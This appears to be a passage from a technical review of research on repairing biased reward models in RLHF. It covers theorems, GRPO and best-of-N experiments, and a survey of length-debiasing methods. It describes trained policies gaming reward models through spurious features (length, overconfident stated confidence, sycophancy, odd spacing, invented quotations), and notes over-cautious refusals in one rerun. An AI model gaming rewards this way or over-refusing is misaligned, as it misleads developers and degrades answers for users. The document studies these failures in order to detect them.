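Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the original scores with one trained on the repaired scores. They classify the repair by the change in true reward, meaning the average real quality of the responses, and by whether any off-target feature changes.

| True reward | Off-target features stay the same | At least one off-target feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
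| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

An example with two spurious features shows how harmful substitution can arise. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of length, stated confidence and true quality, each measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for a score $r$ is

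$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the features are normally distributed and $\beta=1$, training raises each feature's average by the sum of its correlations with the features in the score, including its correlation of 1 with itself. Suppose length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.25 with quality, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Training on the original score raises confidence by $1-0.5=0.5$ and quality by $1+0.25=1.25$. With length removed from the score, training raises both by 1. Compared with training on the original score, confidence ends up 0.5 higher and quality 0.25 lower.

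The reward for confidence is the same with and without the length bonus. Confidence rose because longer answers were less confident, so the bonus had been holding it down. Quality fell because longer answers were slightly better, not because answers became more confident. In this model, both changes are side effects of removing the bonus, not the replacement of one exploit by another that "substitution" suggests.

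### Why a fixed test set can't tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove in the first of their two theorems that no score computed on an audit distribution can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every response. They do this by changing only the starting policy and keeping the reward model, the repair and the test set fixed. The table shows the same change for the example above.

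| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

The correlations describe the starting policy's responses. Both reward models are the same in all five rows, and the test set can be too (for instance, one in which the three features are uncorrelated). Any benchmark therefore gives the same result in every row, although the outcomes differ.

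In the published proof, the correlation between length and confidence is +0.5, rather than the −0.5 in this table, so confidence falls when the length bonus is removed. The definition still counts this as redirection because it includes any change in an off-target feature, whether up or down. A developer would usually welcome a fall in a spurious feature, so the labels "contaminated" and "substitution" can make a repair sound worse than it is.

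The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a benchmark can still provide useful evidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models trained on data with different amounts of label noise. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of up to 0.75 with the resulting policies' performance under best-of-N, and 0.61 under PPO. The proof also requires a test set that differs from the starting policy's responses. If the two match, a developer who knows $\beta$ can weight each test response by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy would do. This estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

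Accuracy benchmarks also don't measure the scale of the scores. If debiasing halves every difference in score, the ranking of responses stays the same, but a policy trained with the same $\beta$ behaves as if the KL penalty were twice as strong. Tie labels pull scores together, so retraining on them could well have this effect. GRPO avoids the problem because it rescales the scores within each group.

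According to the second theorem, measurements on the policies' own responses are enough to tell the outcomes apart. Developers train one policy on the original scores and one on the repaired scores, then compare the average true reward and the average of each spurious feature. These two comparisons define the outcomes, so the proof is short and the theorem is mainly useful as a list of what to report. It assumes that the developer can measure true reward and knows which features are spurious, which is rarely true for open-ended requests.

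### A length penalty in GRPO

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds.

To measure confidence, they asked each policy 1,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. They also tested each policy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The last row of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

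| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the stronger penalty, responses were 34 tokens shorter than with no penalty, and MMLU accuracy stayed about the same. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41, yet stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. None of these changes occurred under GRPO without a penalty, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Lamparth and colleagues classify this result as harmful substitution.

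The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for substitution. Accuracy fell by 0.15 and average stated confidence rose by only 0.04, which widened the gap between them by 0.19. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence clusters on a few high values, and that reinforcement learning aimed at calibration mostly shifts answers among those values. If the same is true of this policy, the 0.04 rise could mean that it said 90% instead of 80% somewhat more often.

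The experiment also doesn't show that the policy earned a higher reward by sounding more certain, because it measured confidence on trivia questions, while the reward model scored responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this directly and suggest checking how the reward model's scores vary with confidence among responses to the same prompt. They also didn't measure how often the policy declined to answer, though they think refusals are unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy. The policy could also have substituted flattery, but the share of correct answers it abandoned when a user questioned them showed no clear trend across the three penalties (58%, 65% and 60%).

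Overcorrection could explain much of the result. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, so there was little excess to remove. The penalty of 4 brought length back to about where it started, and the fall in accuracy to 0.52 could be noise. Accuracy clearly fell with the penalty of 8, which made responses shorter than they had been before training, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

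### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues then retested two corrections for length. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fit a smooth curve of score against length and subtract the curve's value from each response's score. Fein and colleagues find the direction in the reward model's final internal state that separates long responses from short ones, and remove it.

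For the retest, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, and five reward models each picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt. With all prompts pooled, the curve correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so the table shows the average correlation within prompts. It also shows the length-controlled win rate of the responses picked after each correction against those picked before it.

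| Reward model | Original correlation | After curve correction | After direction removal | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 8B from RewardBench 2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
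| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve correction made all three Skywork models favour shorter responses instead of longer ones. A likely reason is that the correction, like ODIN's penalty, relies on a correlation across responses to many prompts. Suppose 100 extra tokens add 0.1 to the score among answers to the same prompt, but prompts that call for longer answers also tend to have higher scores. A curve fitted to all the responses might then rise by 0.4 per 100 tokens. Subtracting it removes the overall correlation between score and length, but leaves a penalty of 0.3 per 100 tokens among answers to the same prompt.

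On school mathematics problems, the error was in the opposite direction. After the curve correction, all five reward models favoured longer answers among answers to the same prompt, and the correlation between reward and length was stronger than before for the four newer models. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for the RewardBench 2 model but changed by less than a percentage point for the others.

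Direction removal brought the within-prompt correlation with length on AlpacaEval closer to zero for all five models and raised the win rate for four. But it lowered the RewardBench 2 model's win rate to 46.2%, the worst in the table, even though that model had almost no length correlation left. The curve correction reversed the correlation most on the smallest Skywork model, and that model's win rate improved slightly. So the within-prompt correlation is the right one to measure for best-of-N, but it still doesn't predict quality very well.

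These results are evidence that a correction can pass its own test and still fail in use, but not evidence of substitution, because the retest tracked only length. It also used one fixed strength for the curve correction. Lamparth and colleagues report that in the original experiments, DPO on the corrected scores raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points.

### How far this reaches repairs to the data

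Both experiments changed a reward model's scores directly, without changing its training pairs. Subtracting a length penalty leaves the rest of the score unchanged, whereas retraining on new pairs can change how the model weighs every feature. The side effects of retraining could therefore be larger or smaller, and neither experiment indicates which.

The argument behind the first theorem still seems to apply, because its example needs only two scoring functions, and the second can come from either subtracting length or retraining on balanced pairs. Lamparth and colleagues expect the result to extend to DPO on altered preference pairs but do not prove it. The fault in the curve correction is less of a concern for data repairs, because a preference pair always compares two responses to the same prompt. Length balancing and counterfactual pairs therefore work on the comparisons that best-of-N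 makes.

The substitution of one style bias for another can also begin in the data. In the bicycle-chain example, relabelling pairs of equal length taught the new reward model to prefer a friendly tone. This risk should be greatest when a repair targets only one feature. RRM targets style more broadly, which leaves the policy fewer substitutes, but style preferences that depend on the prompt remain.

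Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough to establish success in the strict sense. In five works, true reward fell in at least one setting, counting the two corrections in the retest. Another twelve reported better policies but did not measure the off-target features needed to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the repair's effect on a policy's true reward. The table gives the results for repairs to the data.

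| Repair | Measured quality of the policy | Other features measured on the policy | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length balancing by Singhal and colleagues | Fell on RLCD, rose on Stack | None | Overcorrection or harmful substitution on RLCD |
| Length balancing, rerun by Bu and colleagues | Fell | None | Overcorrection or harmful substitution |
| RRM | Rose | Length | Not certified |
| Counterfactual pairs by Kim and colleagues | Rose | None | Not certified |
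| Crome | Rose | Length and refusals | Not certified |
| Reweighted pairs in *Patterning in Practice* | Not measured | None | Undetermined |

Length balancing has performed worst. In the rerun, a GPT-4o judge compared the policy trained with the balanced reward model to one trained with an ordinary reward model. The policy trained with the balanced model won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. Its responses averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training. This looks like overcorrection, but substitution can't be ruled out without other measurements.

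"Not certified" is a much weaker verdict. All three methods in that class clearly raised length-controlled win rates, which is substantial evidence against plain overcorrection. It is unclear whether those gains came with more of some other spurious feature, or whether the judge missed a loss, as MMLU did in the GRPO experiment. Crome comes closest to answering this because its tests also covered refusals of harmless prompts, and the refusal rate hardly changed. Each method's policy results come from a single family of base models, so they don't show how much the outcome depends on the starting policy.

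The standard for success is also very strict, since it requires every off-target feature to stay the same apart from noise, and almost any retraining will change at least one. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in any one feature as redirection, without adjusting for the number of features tested. With ten independent features, each tested at the 5% level, a repair that changed none of them would still appear to change at least one about 40% of the time. They chose this rule to avoid missing real cases. But a developer could reasonably accept a contaminated success if the gain in quality were large and the side effect small.

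The most direct test of RRM against an unwanted feature is less encouraging. Hahm and colleagues used responses in which a biased feature accompanied higher quality, and measured how often trained policies produced the feature. PPO training increased the rate under all three robust reward models they tested. The rate approached 100% with WARM but peaked at 67% with RRM and 59% with InfoRM. RRM and InfoRM also improved response quality less than WARM did. With best-of-N, the feature and the win rate rose together in nearly the same way regardless of which reward model selected the responses. The causal analysis of perfectly correlated features would predict this.

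Fixed tests can also miss an improvement. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with Contrast Instructions, the earlier method that pairs prompts with responses to similar prompts. Fine-tuning a reward model on this data changed its accuracy on preference tests by at most one point, but human raters found the resulting PPO policy more useful than the one trained with the original reward model, by 57.8% to 50.9%. This was a single run, but it suggests that developers could discard a useful fix by relying on accuracy alone.

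### Checks on the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair on what policies produce. Their main proposals apply to repaired data as well as to edited scores.

- Run best-of-N or a short PPO or GRPO run with both the original and the repaired reward model, and compare the quality of the responses.
- Track at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy in those responses, whichever feature the repair targets.
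- Repeat the comparison with at least two starting policies from different model families.
- Report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the repair.

The second starting policy matters because the starting policy alone decided the outcome in the numerical example. The GRPO experiment used only one starting policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it doesn't show how common harmful substitution is.

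Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying weaker versions of the same correction if quality falls. If one improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something informative. If the correction changes the data, developers could vary the share of new pairs in the training set. Chen and colleagues' length-regularised labelling, for example, worked best with a moderate penalty.

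Even a repair that passes every check could have increased a feature that nobody measured. Lamparth and colleagues say that passing supports only "no substitution within the measured panel". A policy can exploit many other features. An automated search tested 17 candidate features on the Skywork reward model from the GRPO experiment, and the reward model favoured ten that a strong language-model judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

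A policy can also move towards a feature that isn't on the recommended list. Miao and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, reran Singhal and colleagues' PPO length penalty on three newer base models. The win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. Measurements of length, confidence and sycophancy could easily have missed these refusals. Miao and colleagues noticed them in the policy's responses but did not measure whether they were more common with the penalty than without it.
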